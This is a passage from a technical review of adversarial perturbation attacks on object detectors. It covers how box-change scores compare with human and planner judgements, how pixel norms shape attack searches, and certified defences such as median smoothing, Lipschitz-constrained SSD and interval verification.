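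Small differences can be hard to see. *RAWDet-7* (2026) asked 53 people to compare new and old annotations of the same images. They preferred the new ones in 75.6% of 1,325 comparisons, but a few said they had to zoom in quite a bit to decide.

### Which of two outputs looks better?

An attack usually changes several boxes at once, so judgements of whole images are more relevant to scoring attacks. Otani and colleagues collected such judgements to test OC-cost. They ran two detectors, RetinaNet and YOLOF, on 1,057 COCO images and asked three in-house annotators which output looked better. They kept the judgements of the two annotators who agreed most, then dropped the images on which those two disagreed, which left 772 images.

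| Score | Agreement with the annotators |
|---|---|
| OC-cost, λ = 0.5, β = 0.6 | 0.806 |
| OC-cost, λ = 0.2, β = 0.6 | 0.795 |
| mAP on the single image | 0.696 |
| OC-cost, λ = 0.5, β = 0.3 | 0.58 |

Guessing would score 0.5. At its best setting, OC-cost agreed with the annotators on about 85 more images than mAP did. But Otani and colleagues chose that setting using the same 772 images and report no test on new ones, so its agreement score of 0.806 is probably somewhat optimistic. They had also picked images on which different settings of OC-cost favoured different detectors, so the sample is better suited to choosing between settings than to estimating how often OC-cost agrees with people in general.

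The annotators agreed only moderately. Krippendorff's α, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.46 for the two who agreed most. These two gave different answers on 27% of the images, so no score can match both of them on those images.

For scoring attacks, lowering β to 0.3 solves the problem of same-class ghosts, but it also makes the score much worse at predicting which output people prefer (0.58), possibly because it counts a mislabelled box as two errors. The lower setting might do better on images full of ghosts from a fabrication attack, but the experiment did not test this, because its images contained the ordinary mistakes of two detectors.

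### Counting fish with faulty boxes

In *Do Object Detection Localization Errors Affect Human Performance and Trust?*, de Witte, Strafforello and van Gemert (2024) tested whether box errors make people perform worse, which preferences don't show. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk counted the sea creatures in 30 aquarium pictures, with about 36 people in each of seven conditions. The pictures had no boxes in one condition and correct boxes in another. In the others, the researchers shifted every box to an IoU of 0.5, added as many false boxes as there were real ones, removed half of the boxes, or used dots instead of boxes. Participants who had seen boxes or dots then answered 12 questions about their trust in the system, which gave a score out of 100.

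The last two columns of this table give two box-change scores for the same conditions, with the correct boxes as the reference. Neither column accounts for overlaps between neighbouring boxes. The transport cost is Prokhorov and Kalinin's version of OC-cost without confidence, with λ = 0.5 and β = 0.6.

| Boxes shown | Mean counting error | Seconds per image | Trust | obj_degrad | Transport cost |
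|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.5 | 17.0 | 63.7 | 1 | 0 |
| All shifted to IoU 0.5 | 1.3 | 29.7 | 62.5 | 0.5 | about 0.13 |
| Twice as many | 2.5 | 21.9 | 28.8 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Half removed | 2.2 | 17.9 | 23.9 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| None | 3.7 | 18.6 | – | 0 | 0.60 |

Shifting the boxes had no significant effect on counting accuracy or trust, although people took nearly 13 seconds longer per image. Extra and missing boxes significantly increased the counting error and cut trust by more than half. obj_degrad, which does not count extra boxes, has the same value when the boxes are shifted as when half of them are removed. The transport cost ranks the conditions in roughly the same order as people's errors and trust do.

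That is a point in favour of transport, but participants could get the right answer by counting boxes without checking where they were, and de Witte and colleagues suspect that many did. Shifted boxes might matter much more to a radiologist who has to find the edge of a tumour. The way a system displays its detections also matters, since the mean error fell to 0.7 when participants saw a correctly placed dot on each creature instead of a box.

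### Looking wrong and being dangerous

In a self-driving car, the detections go to a planner, the software that chooses the car's path. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, score a detector by how much its errors change the plan. They train a neural network to predict where the car will be over roughly the next four seconds, given a map and a list of boxes. They run it once with the true boxes and once with the detected ones, and add up the differences between the two predictions at each time step:

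$$\text{PKL} = \sum_{\Delta} D_{\text{KL}}\big(\, p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \text{true boxes}) \,\big\|\, p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid \text{detected boxes}) \,\big)$$

Here x is the car's position and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The PKL is 0 if the detections are perfect. To measure an attack, the clean prediction could replace the true boxes.

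Philion and colleagues then removed five vehicles from each scene, varying which five. The nuScenes Detection Score (NDS), which combines mAP with errors in position, size and heading, stayed roughly the same, but PKL gave a larger penalty when the missing vehicles were near or fast. In one real scene, the detector drew boxes for several people who were not there, but the car was waiting at a traffic light and PKL ranked the output among the best. An observer asked to judge the boxes might well have ranked it among the worst.

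People can judge danger when asked about it directly. Philion and colleagues showed Mechanical Turk workers two faulty sets of detections for the same scene and asked which was more dangerous. Over 75 scenes and 730 responses, the workers agreed with PKL 79% of the time and NDS 21%. The researchers chose scenes on which the two scores disagreed, so these figures do not apply to driving scenes in general. Comments such as "Herbie runs into an object" (Herbie is the car) also suggest that some workers misunderstood the task.

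The direction of a box error affects a car's planning as well as viewers' preferences. *Rethink 3D Object Detection from Physical World* (2025) treats a detection as unsafe if it places an object's nearest surface too far beyond its true position, because the car may then brake too late. Placing the surface too close tends to make the car stop early. Suppose a simple system estimates distance from the height of the box in the image, and the car ahead is 20 metres away. A box with half the correct area puts it at 28 metres, and a box with twice the area puts it at 14. Both boxes have an IoU of 0.5, but the smaller one is more dangerous, and people also like it less.

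The two kinds of judgement do not always agree. Viewers preferred boxes that cover the front of an object, but for a car ahead in the same lane, the position of the rear matters most for planning. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) notes that overlap scores do not single out errors such as a box that fails to cover the near side of an obstacle.

*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) found evidence on the other side when it compared detection scores with outcomes in simulated driving. A planner-based score had correlations of 0.78 with driving quality and 0.77 with the number of collisions, but scores based on mAP did better, and NDS predicted outcomes better than plain mAP. The study used a single planner, and *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* (2021) warns that planner-based scores may vary drastically between planners.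 The 2021 paper proposes measuring the error in an object's distance from the vehicle, in metres. All of this work uses 3D boxes, so applying it to boxes in a photograph takes an extra step, such as the distance estimate above.

The simulated-driving result is a good reason to keep using mAP to compare detectors that make ordinary mistakes. It is a much weaker reason to score an attack with an average, because an attacker can choose which object to remove. If the perturbation removes one of twenty boxes in a scene, obj_degrad is 0.95 and the transport cost is 0.03, whether the missing box belonged to a parked car across the street or to the car braking just ahead.

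## How do L2 and other norms steer the search for a perturbation?

Researchers searching for a perturbation want a small image distance and a large box change, but these aims conflict. They combine the two in three main ways, which support different conclusions about the detector.

### Three formulations

Let ℒ(δ) measure the damage to the detector's output, with higher values for more damage. For example, it could be the detector's training loss or 1 − obj_degrad.

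$$\text{Fixed budget:} \quad \max_{\delta} \ \mathcal{L}(\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

$$\text{Weighted sum:} \quad \min_{\delta} \ \|\delta\|_p - c\,\mathcal{L}(\delta)$$

$$\text{Separate objectives:} \quad \min_{\delta} \ \|\delta\|_p \ \text{ and } \ \max_{\delta} \ \mathcal{L}(\delta)$$

Suppose a search has to choose among four perturbations:

| Perturbation | L2 norm | Damage |
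|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.1 |
| B | 5 | 0.4 |
| C | 8 | 0.9 |
| D | 6 | 0.3 |

With a fixed budget of 7, the answer is B. The weighted sum gives A if c is below 7.5 and C if it is above. A search with separate objectives returns A, B and C, and drops D because B is both smaller and more damaging than D. *MOS-Attack* (2025) would call A, B and C the Pareto set, and their pairs of values the Pareto front. When plotted, the front is the trade-off curve between norm and damage.

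No value of c selects B, even though B does the most damage of any perturbation with a norm below 8. B scores better than A only when c is above 10, and better than C only when c is below 6. A weighted sum cannot select any point where the front bends inwards, as it does at B.

A fixed-budget result shows how much damage one search achieved within the limit. *LipSSD* (2026), a paper on making detectors more robust, describes attacks on detectors in this form. The result is a lower bound on the worst possible damage, because a better search might find a more harmful perturbation of the same size. It doesn't show whether a smaller change would have been enough, because the search's objective doesn't penalize larger changes within the limit. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers* (2024) compares sample images from several attacks on DETR. PGD (projected gradient descent),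 the standard fixed-budget method, changed these images much more visibly than the paper's own attack, though the two did similar damage on COCO.

One can also fix the amount of damage and search for the perturbation with the smallest norm that causes it. If the required damage is 0.5, the answer in the table is C. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) explains that researchers often use a fixed bound instead, since the exact minimum is hard to find because networks are nonlinear and have many inputs. If a search finds a perturbation that causes the required damage, its norm is an upper bound on that minimum.

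The weighted sum gives one point on the trade-off curve, and c and the pixel scale determine which one. If the norms above are in levels out of 255 and c is 5, the search selects A. If pixel values are instead scaled from 0 to 1, every norm is 255 times smaller, and the search selects C with the same c. When one attack has a smaller norm and another does more damage, ranking them requires deciding how much added visibility the extra damage justifies.

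When the norm and the damage are separate objectives, the reader makes that decision and can use the Pareto front to find the damage at a given norm or the norm for a given damage. *Towards Robust Universal Perturbation Attacks* (2026), which looks for single perturbations that work on many images, describes both this version and one that limits the change to each pixel. *MOS-Attack* also uses Pareto optimization, but it doesn't produce such a curve because its competing objectives are several loss functions, none of which is a norm.

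### What each norm favours

Suppose each level of change in three pixel values raises a detector's loss by 6, 3 and 2 respectively, and no value can change by more than 100 levels.

| Budget | Most damaging change | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| L∞ ≤ 4 | (4, 4, 4) | 44 |
| L2 ≤ 7 | (6, 3, 2) | 49 |
| L0 ≤ 1 | (100, 0, 0) | 600 |

Under an L∞ budget, changing one value less doesn't let the others change more, so every value changes by the full amount, producing a faint change everywhere. An L0 budget counts the changed values and ignores the size of each change, so it favours a few extreme changes. An L2 budget lies in between, with larger changes where the detector is more sensitive. These patterns assume that the detector's response is proportional to the change. For real detectors that is true only of small changes, but the tendencies carry over.

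*Out-of-the-box* reports attacks on detectors under both L2 and L0 limits. In attacks meant to remove a detection, the SA attack, with an L2 limit of 4/255, had an average L2 of 0.015, an LPIPS of 0.023 and a success rate of 4.4%. SparseRS, which could change only 0.5% of the pixels, had an average L2 of 0.041, an LPIPS of 0.244 and a success rate of 13.0%. SparseRS changed the image far more by both measures, so its higher success rate doesn't make it the better attack. Williams (2023), in *Black Box Sparse Adversarial Attack via Multi Objective Optimisation*, also criticises SparseRS for the distortion it causes in attacks on classifiers.

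The choice of norm can also decide which of two searches appears better. *Generating Minimalist Adversarial Perturbations to Test Object-Detection Models* (McIntyre-Garcia, Heymans and colleagues, 2024) presents TM-EVO, a method that minimises a weighted sum of three terms: the detector's average confidence, the share of pixels changed, and a normalised L2 distance. TM-EVO starts with high weights on the two image terms. Whenever ten rounds pass without progress, it lowers those weights by 5% and raises the weight on confidence by the same proportion.

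The TM-EVO paper compares its method with an earlier search, EvoAttack, on five COCO and five KITTI images. Both methods succeeded in every run, and TM-EVO changed 60.8% fewer pixels (L0) on average. Measured in L2, its perturbations were 30.9% smaller for Faster R-CNN (a convolutional detector), about the same for DETR on COCO, and 10.2% larger for DETR on KITTI. TM-EVO therefore looks better in L0 but worse in L2 for DETR on KITTI.

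McIntyre-Garcia and colleagues conclude that perturbations against DETR can be shrunk less. Ten images are weak evidence for that, and the search stops at its first success instead of continuing to reduce the norm. An attack also counts as successful once no detection has a confidence above 0.9, so an object still detected at 0.85 counts as gone.

Budgets in different norms are on different scales. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six election security experts looked at physical examples of attacks on classifiers and voted on which noise levels were imperceptible. The chosen limits were 16/255 (about 0.06) in L∞, 2 in L2 and 20 in L1. The largest limit is more than 300 times the smallest, though the panel judged the noise imperceptible at all three.

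### Why a raw L2 value needs an image size

For an image with N colour values, the L2 and L∞ norms constrain each other:

$$\|\delta\|_\infty \ \le\ \|\delta\|_2 \ \le\ \sqrt{N}\,\|\delta\|_\infty$$

The left inequality holds because the L2 sum includes the square of the largest change, and the right one holds because none of the N terms can be larger than that square.

For the 640 by 480 colour image used earlier, N = 921,600 and √N = 960. If the L∞ norm is 8 levels, the L2 norm can be anywhere from 8, when a single value changes, to 7,680, when all of them change by 8. Likewise, an L2 norm of 960 could come from a practically invisible change of one level in every value, or from five pixels that each change by about 248 levels in all three colours, from almost black to almost white.

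Dividing the L2 norm by √N gives the root-mean-square (RMS) change, which is the square root of MSE and, like MSE, is comparable across image sizes. An L2 norm of 960 is an RMS change of 4 levels in an image of 160 by 120 pixels, 1 level at 640 by 480, and half a level at 1280 by 960. The L2 norm also depends on the pixel scale, so a norm of 960 on a scale of 0 to 255 becomes 3.76 on a scale of 0 to 1.

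Papers often don't say how they scale or normalise the L2 norm. *TrackFlood* (2026), on attacks that slow down object trackers, cites an average L2 norm of about 0.021 from an earlier attack. As a raw norm on a 0-to-1 scale, this would be equivalent to changing fewer than 30 colour values by one level each, which is too small for a plausible attack. The figure is presumably an RMS change, equal to about 5.4 levels on a 0-to-255 scale. The L2 values in *Out-of-the-box* also look normalised, because they would be implausibly small as raw norms.

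*TrackFlood* itself uses an L∞ limit of 8/255 and warns that the two figures are not directly comparable. By the inequality, this limit keeps the RMS change at or below 0.031, but an RMS change of 0.021 still allows a few pixels to go from black to white.

Padding can also distort the normalised figure. Many detectors add grey bars to an image to fit their input shape. *TrackFlood* keeps its perturbation out of these bars because someone attacking a real camera could not control them. If a 640 by 480 picture is padded to 640 by 640, including the bars in N lowers the RMS change by 13%, although the picture looks the same.

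### The Butterfly search

Doan and colleagues use three separate objectives. They minimise the L2 norm of the perturbation, minimise obj_degrad, and maximise obj_dist, a score meant to reward changes far from any detected object. They are interested in distant changes partly because, in driving, something at the roadside might disturb the detection of a vehicle ahead.

Their search uses NSGA-II, a genetic algorithm that keeps a population of candidates and repeatedly recombines and randomly alters the better ones. The population starts with 100 random perturbations and one that changes nothing. Candidates that no other candidate beats on all counts get rank 1, the best of the remainder get rank 2, and so on. Between two candidates of equal rank, the algorithm selects the one with fewer similar solutions around it, which keeps the population varied. The search needs only the detector's output,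 not its gradients.

Doan and colleagues used this search to compare YOLOv5 and DETR, and found that DETR degraded more and under smaller perturbations. They changed only the right half of each image, which is a good design because any effect on the left half must come from a distance.

The results are less informative than the method because Doan and colleagues plot only the best solution for each objective. The full fronts would show whether DETR is more fragile at every perturbation size or only at the extremes. The best solution for the L2 objective is uninformative, since the L2 norm is smallest when the image is unchanged.

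The search may also have missed smaller perturbations that harm YOLOv5, because it starts from 101 candidates and a KITTI image has more than a million colour values. No one judged whether the changes were visible.

### A problem in the distance objective

Doan and colleagues describe obj_dist in prose and also print it as an algorithm, and the two disagree. In outline, the calculation has four steps:

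1. Give each pixel a value equal to its distance from the centre of the nearest detected box.
2. If the pixel lies inside a box or within a small margin around it, replace that value with a penalty.
3. Multiply the value by the pixel's largest colour change.
4. Add up the results and divide by a number of pixels.

The text defines the penalty in step 2 as the negative of the average distance, but the algorithm negates the average twice, once when storing it and again when assigning the penalty, so the penalty is positive. If the average distance is 200 pixels, a pixel inside the box should have a value of −200 but gets +200. A pixel just outside the box, 60 pixels from its centre, has a value of 60. The objective therefore rewards changing the object more than changing the pixels next to it, which is the opposite of its purpose.

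In step 4, the prose and the variable's name refer to unperturbed pixels, but the formula counts perturbed ones. The formula matches the stated aim, which is to favor a few large changes far from an object over many tiny ones near it. For example, 1,000 pixels that change by 2 levels at a distance of 50 have the same sum, 100,000, as 10 pixels that change by 50 levels at a distance of 200. Dividing by the number of perturbed pixels gives 100 and 10,000, which clearly favors the distant change. Dividing by the number of unperturbed pixels in a 640 by 480 image gives about 0.33 for both.

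Doan and colleagues report obj_dist values of about 0.5, which the printed formula cannot produce because each changed pixel contributes a distance of many pixels multiplied by at least one level. Their code probably rescales something or differs from the printed formula. Anyone who reimplements the objective must also define its value for the unchanged image, where the formula gives 0 divided by 0.

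Even with these corrections, obj_dist depends on a perturbation's strength as well as its distance. Doubling the strength of a perturbation outside the boxes doubles the score, which works against the L2 objective. These problems don't affect the definitions of the L2 norm or obj_degrad, and the restriction to the right half keeps the changes away from objects on the left regardless of obj_dist. But obj_dist could still have steered the search towards different perturbations.

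*Corrupting Attention* later tested attention, the part of DETR-type detectors that Doan and colleagues suspected. Its attack uses gradients to push the encoder's attention towards a chosen pattern, and several quite different patterns caused substantial damage. This supports the idea that attention is a weak point, but it doesn't show that attention caused the difference in the Butterfly experiment.

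### Moving the change onto the objects

A weighted sum can also control where the image changes. *Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adds a perceptibility term to the attack loss, with a weight of 0.1 for perceptibility and 1 for the attack. Its method, LGP, penalises changes in the background more than changes near the centre of an object. Up to a constant, the penalty is 0 at the centre of a box, 0.5 at its corners and 1 outside an enlarged version of the box. An L2 term, also weighted by location, limits the total change. LGP updates the penalties as it runs, to concentrate on objects that the detector still finds.

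This is the reverse of the Butterfly search, which rewards changes far from objects. Li and colleagues argue that background changes are mostly redundant and easy to see on smooth surfaces, but their results show that these changes still contribute a lot to the damage. On one detector, an ordinary PGD attack lowered mAP from 83.3 to 10.0. When they erased the part of the perturbation outside the objects, mAP rose to 54.4. The same step raised mAP under LGP from 4.0 to 19.0.

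They also compared LGP with PGD at several budgets, which gives a rough trade-off curve. The table shows the results for Faster R-CNN, which has an mAP of 51.0 on clean images. PSNR-B is a version of PSNR that also penalises blocky artefacts, and higher values mean less change.

| Search | PSNR-B (dB) | mAP at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, budget 2 | 42.0 | 14.3 |
| PGD, budget 3 | 39.4 | 8.0 |
| PGD, budget 4 | 37.6 | 5.0 |
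| PGD, budget 8 | 34.4 | 2.4 |
| LGP, 50 steps | 40.7 | 1.5 |
| LGP, 150 steps | 43.6 | 1.5 |

With 150 steps, LGP does more damage than every PGD result and changes the image less. With 50 steps, it does more damage than PGD at a budget of 2 but also changes the image more. PSNR-B probably favours LGP because it is based on squared pixel changes. LGP minimises pixel differences directly, while PGD limits the largest change and is not designed to reduce the squared changes. The comparison gives no L∞ value for LGP.

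The ranking depends on the measure. The vanishing attack from TOG by Chow and colleagues left Faster R-CNN with an mAP of 3.3. Its PSNR-B was worse than that of LGP with 50 steps (39.2 against 40.7), but it did better on IW-SSIM, a relative of SSIM (0.40 against 0.52, where lower is better), and on FID (1.70 against 1.96). FID compares the feature statistics of two sets of images, so it can't show that people would miss the change in any one image, although Li and colleagues take an average FID below 2.50 to mean that the perturbations are imperceptible.

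### Success against distortion

*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (Phuc, Vuong and colleagues, 2025) starts from the reversed problem of finding the smallest norm at which the detector fails. The implemented search instead changes pixels inside the detected boxes in small steps and stops at a target amount of distortion, at a target success rate, or when no boxes remain. It finds the first successful perturbation along one path, which doesn't necessarily have the smallest norm.

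They also measure distortion with a correlation instead of a norm:

$$D(x, x') = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})(x'_i - \bar{x}')}{\sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_i (x'_i - \bar{x}')^2}}$$

Here x and x′ are the clean and perturbed images, and the bars denote their average pixel values. Phuc and colleagues chose this measure because it is robust to image scale and takes less computation than SSIM. However, uniform changes in brightness do not affect it. If every value in a 640 by 480 image rises by 50 levels without reaching the limit of 255, D is 0 while the L2 norm is 48,000.

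Across five sizes of YOLOv8, success was above 80% at a distortion of 10% and rose slowly after that. Ten percent may sound small, but it is a large change. For noise that is unrelated to the picture,

$$D = 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + r^2}}$$

where r is the standard deviation of the noise divided by that of the image. A D of 0.10 means that r is 0.48. In a photograph whose pixel values have a standard deviation of 60 levels, this is noise of about 29 levels RMS, or a PSNR of about 19 dB. An L∞ budget of 8 can't exceed 8 levels RMS, which on the same photograph is a D below 0.01. Perturbations computed from gradients aren't entirely unrelated to the picture, so this conversion is only approximate.

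Larger models needed more distortion. For a picture of a bear, D was 0.0004 for the smallest YOLOv8 model and 0.056 for the largest, or about 2 and 21 levels RMS by the same conversion. Phuc and colleagues note that the change becomes more visible with larger models, although elsewhere they call their perturbations imperceptible. They don't report testing visibility with viewers.

The success rates depend on the detector's settings too. The 80% figure is for a confidence threshold of 0.75, at which a box whose confidence falls to 0.7 counts as missing. Lower thresholds required more distortion. In the later comparisons between models, "success" is the relative fall in mAP, not the share of images on which the attack succeeded, so a drop from 33.26 to 2.93 appears as 91.19%.

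### Fixed budgets in recent work

Most detector attacks that state a norm still use a fixed L∞ budget. Of the 23 attacks surveyed by Nguyen and colleagues, eight use L∞ and four use L2, with one attack in both groups. *TrackFlood* uses L∞ because it limits the change to every pixel and because it is the convention, which makes results easier to compare.

Perturbations with the same budget can still distort images by very different amounts. *RAID* (2025), a benchmark for programs that recognise AI-generated pictures, includes perturbed images at three L∞ budgets. At 16/255, the average LPIPS was 0.24, with a standard deviation of 0.13 across images. *RAID* does not call any of its perturbations imperceptible.

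The fixed-budget approach is more informative with several budgets and a control. Without a control, a fall in accuracy could mean only that the detector handles any noise of that size badly. *Adversarial Attack and Disturbance Detection by Hadamard-Coded Output Representations for Object Detection* (2026) tests Faster R-CNN on driving images at seven strengths from 0.25 to 16. Adversarial perturbations lowered its accuracy steadily as the strength increased, while two kinds of ordinary disturbance had no effect up to a strength of 4 and only a slight effect beyond it. *TrackFlood* also compares its attack with random noise at the same budget.

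## Can a limit on the L2 norm guarantee a limit on box change?

A limit on the L2 norm can guarantee a limit on box change for detectors built or modified for the purpose, but the limits proved so far are very small. Testing a detector with attacks cannot prove such a limit. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with provable stability, describes a pattern of defences that worked until someone improved the attack. A proof covers every perturbation within the budget, including those nobody has tried. Norms make such proofs possible, which is the main reason researchers still use them even though they predict visibility poorly.

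### From pixels to box edges

A function g is Lipschitz if its output never changes by more than a fixed multiple, L, of the change in its input:

$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \le L\,\|\delta\|_2$$

Suppose g returns the positions of a box's four edges, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and L is 10. With an L2 budget of 0.5, the four edge movements together have an L2 norm of at most 5 pixels. For a box of 100 by 100 pixels, the IoU with the original is lowest when every edge moves inwards by 2.5 pixels, which shrinks the box to 95 by 95 and gives an IoU of 0.90.

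The true worst case may be milder than the bound. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) uses the same step for networks that label every pixel, and notes that the bound is pessimistic because it allows output changes that no permitted input can cause.

A detector's final list of boxes is not Lipschitz, because a box disappears abruptly when its confidence falls below the threshold. The bound therefore has to apply to the detector's outputs before thresholding. If a box has confidence 0.8, the threshold is 0.5 and the confidence has a Lipschitz constant of 0.1, the box cannot disappear until the L2 norm of the image change reaches 3.

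A useful L is hard to find. A network's constant is at most the product of its layers' constants, and a linear layer's constant is the largest factor by which it can stretch any input. Sixteen layers that can each double a change give a product of 65,536. In the example above, this bound would allow the edges to move by more than 32,000 pixels, which is too loose to be useful. The real constant is probably far smaller, but computing it exactly is intractable for deep networks. Researchers can avoid this problem by averaging over noise or by building layers that cannot stretch their input.

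### Median smoothing

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, use noise to turn an existing detector into one with a guarantee, without retraining it:

1. Make many copies of the image, add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and run the detector on all of them.
2. Arrange the boxes so that each position in the list refers to the same object in every copy.
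3. For each coordinate, output the median over the copies.
4. Use a lower and a higher percentile of the same values as limits on where an attack could move that median.

If h_p(x) is the p-th percentile of a coordinate over noisy copies of image x, and Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, then for every δ with an L2 norm below ε:

$$h_{\underline{p}}(x) \le h_p(x+\delta) \le h_{\overline{p}}(x) \qquad \underline{p} = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right) \qquad \overline{p} = \Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

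Chiang and colleagues use ε = 0.36 and σ = 0.25, so ε/σ is 1.44. For the median, the two percentiles are 7.5% and 92.5%. These limits hold because a perturbation moves the centre of the noise cloud, but the old and new clouds still overlap. If the detector puts a box's left edge below pixel 107 in 92.5% of the noisy copies, it still does so in at least half of them after any shift of length 0.36, so the median cannot rise above 107. Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction, so only the L2 length of the shift matters.

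Averaging the coordinates instead would give a much weaker bound. Suppose every noisy copy puts the left edge at pixel 320 of an image 640 pixels wide. The percentile bound is then exactly 320, but the corresponding bound for the mean runs from 48 to 592, because it depends only on the average and the range of possible values.

Each of the four edges has a lower and an upper limit, which gives 16 extreme boxes, and the lowest IoU among them is the worst case. Suppose a 100-pixel square box matches the ground truth. If each edge can move by up to 14 pixels either way, the worst-case IoU is 0.52 and the box passes a threshold of 0.5. At 15 pixels it is 0.49 and the box fails. The label counts as a fifth coordinate and must be the same at both percentiles. Missing boxes get infinite coordinates, so a box that is absent from more than 7.5% of the copies has no finite upper limit and cannot pass.

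Step 2 causes trouble because one missing detection shifts every later entry in the list. Chiang and colleagues therefore group the boxes by label and location and sort them within each group. They also remove most of the noise with a separate network before detection. Their results on COCO, with 2,000 noisy copies per image, are:

| Detector | Original AP | AP after smoothing | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|
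| YOLOv3 | 48.7% | 31.9% | 4.2% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.3% | 30.5% | 1.7% |
| Faster R-CNN | 50.5% | 29.9% | 1.5% |

Certified AP is a lower bound on the score under any attack within the budget. It counts a detection as correct only if its worst-case IoU with the ground truth passes 0.5. It also allows for the largest number of boxes that a perturbation could produce, so the bound covers fabrication. The guarantee applies to the smoothed detector, not to the original YOLOv3, and it is statistical, with 99.999% confidence in each estimated limit.

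Smoothing lowers YOLOv3's accuracy on clean images by about a third. It also takes 2,000 detector runs per image, so a detector that normally needs 10 milliseconds per image would take 20 seconds.

The smoothed detector may be much more robust than the 4.2% bound guarantees. When Chiang and colleagues attacked it within the same budget, recall fell by only 1.1%, and they conclude that their bound is probably loose. But their attack estimated gradients from just five noisy copies, so a stronger attack might reduce recall further.

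*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) bounds the output change directly in a chosen distance, such as 1 − IoU. The method returns the noisy output with the smallest median distance to the others, then finds a radius R around it that contains a large enough share of the outputs. An attack can move the result by at most 3R. To guarantee an IoU of at least 0.5, R can be at most 1/6, so at the noise settings above, more than 92.5% of the noisy boxes would need an IoU of at least 0.83 with the central one.

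### Limiting every layer

*LipSSD* modifies SSD, a convolutional detector that predicts all its boxes in one pass. It replaces the convolutions with ones that can't enlarge a change, and replaces the activation functions and most of the pooling steps to suit. One overlapping pooling step remains, with a Lipschitz constant of 3. The researchers did not attempt a transformer, because limiting the Lipschitz constant of its attention layers is still an open problem.

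These changes limit how far the class scores can move. But the part of the network that computes box coordinates has no such limit, and the confidence threshold and non-maximum suppression are unchanged. The paper therefore offers no certificate for the boxes, and its evidence for robustness comes only from running attacks.

The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5 under TOG's vanishing attack. SLipSSD is a less tightly constrained version. The RMS column shows the L2 budget converted to levels out of 255, using image sizes of 300 by 300 for VOC and 1024 by 1024 for KITTI and LARD, a set of runway images.

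| Images | L2 budget | RMS change | SSD | SLipSSD | LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 0 | 0 | 78.7 | 65.1 | 56.6 |
| VOC | 3 | 1.5 | 2.2 | 19.5 | 37.4 |
| VOC | 5 | 2.5 | 0.9 | 7.3 | – |
| KITTI | 0 | 0 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 76.8 |
| KITTI | 1 | 0.14 | 32.7 | 76.3 | 75.9 |
| KITTI | 3 | 0.43 | 1.6 | 43.2 | 64.9 |
| LARD | 0 | 0 | 95.1 | 95.4 | 94.8 |
| LARD | 1 | 0.14 | 16.0 | 24.4 | 47.7 |

LipSSD loses 22 points of clean accuracy on VOC but only 3 on KITTI and almost none on LARD. Part of the drop on VOC may occur because the constraints rule out pretrained weights. Training takes about twice as long, but running the finished detector takes no extra computation.

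Other attacks did more damage. On LARD, an attack on the box coordinates cut LipSSD to 20.3 and SSD to 1.6. On VOC, the same kind of attack left LipSSD at 33.2, while an attack on the class scores left it at 16.6, so the unconstrained box branch, though a plausible cause, may not fully explain LipSSD's losses.

The constraints can also be combined with adversarial training, which trains a detector on attacked images. At a budget of 5 on VOC, adversarially trained SLipSSD did better than adversarially trained SSD on the four attacks not used in training (53.7 against 38.4 for mislabelling), but slightly worse on the two used in training.

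### Interval arithmetic on IoU

Formal verification calculates the range of outputs that a fixed network can produce from a set of inputs. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) applies it to IoU in two steps. Existing software first finds an interval for each box coordinate, and the paper's method then turns the four intervals into a lower bound on the IoU with the ground truth.

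The simplest way to do the second step is to propagate intervals through each operation in the IoU formula. For example, if a ground-truth box is 100 by 100 pixels and each edge of the predicted box is within 5 pixels of the matching edge, the predicted area is between 8,100 and 12,100 square pixels, and the shared area is between 8,100 and 10,000. The lower bound on IoU is then 8,100 / (10,000 + 12,100 − 8,100) ≈ 0.58. This bound is too low because it combines the largest predicted box with the smallest overlap, and no single box has both.

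Cohen and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that IoU falls whenever an edge moves away from its true position. The worst box therefore has each edge at one end of its interval, so checking these extreme boxes gives the exact minimum IoU for the intervals, here 0.81. When edges can move by 7 pixels, the simple method gives 0.47 and the exact method gives 0.74, so only the exact method certifies the box at a threshold of 0.5.

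They tested both on 40 images of handwritten digits and 40 of runways, with a limit on the change to each pixel value (L∞). The table shows the share of boxes certified at an IoU of 0.5 when the first step used the tightest of the three programs they tried. The conversion to levels assumes that pixel values run from 0 to 1.

| Images | L∞ limit | In levels out of 255 | Simple intervals | Exact minimum |
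|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 97.4% | 100% |
| Digits | 0.0004 | 0.10 | 0% | 66.6% |
| Digits | 0.0006 | 0.15 | 0% | 7.7% |
| Runways | 0.0004 | 0.10 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Runways | 0.0006 | 0.15 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| Runways | 0.0008 | 0.20 | 0% | 27.8% |

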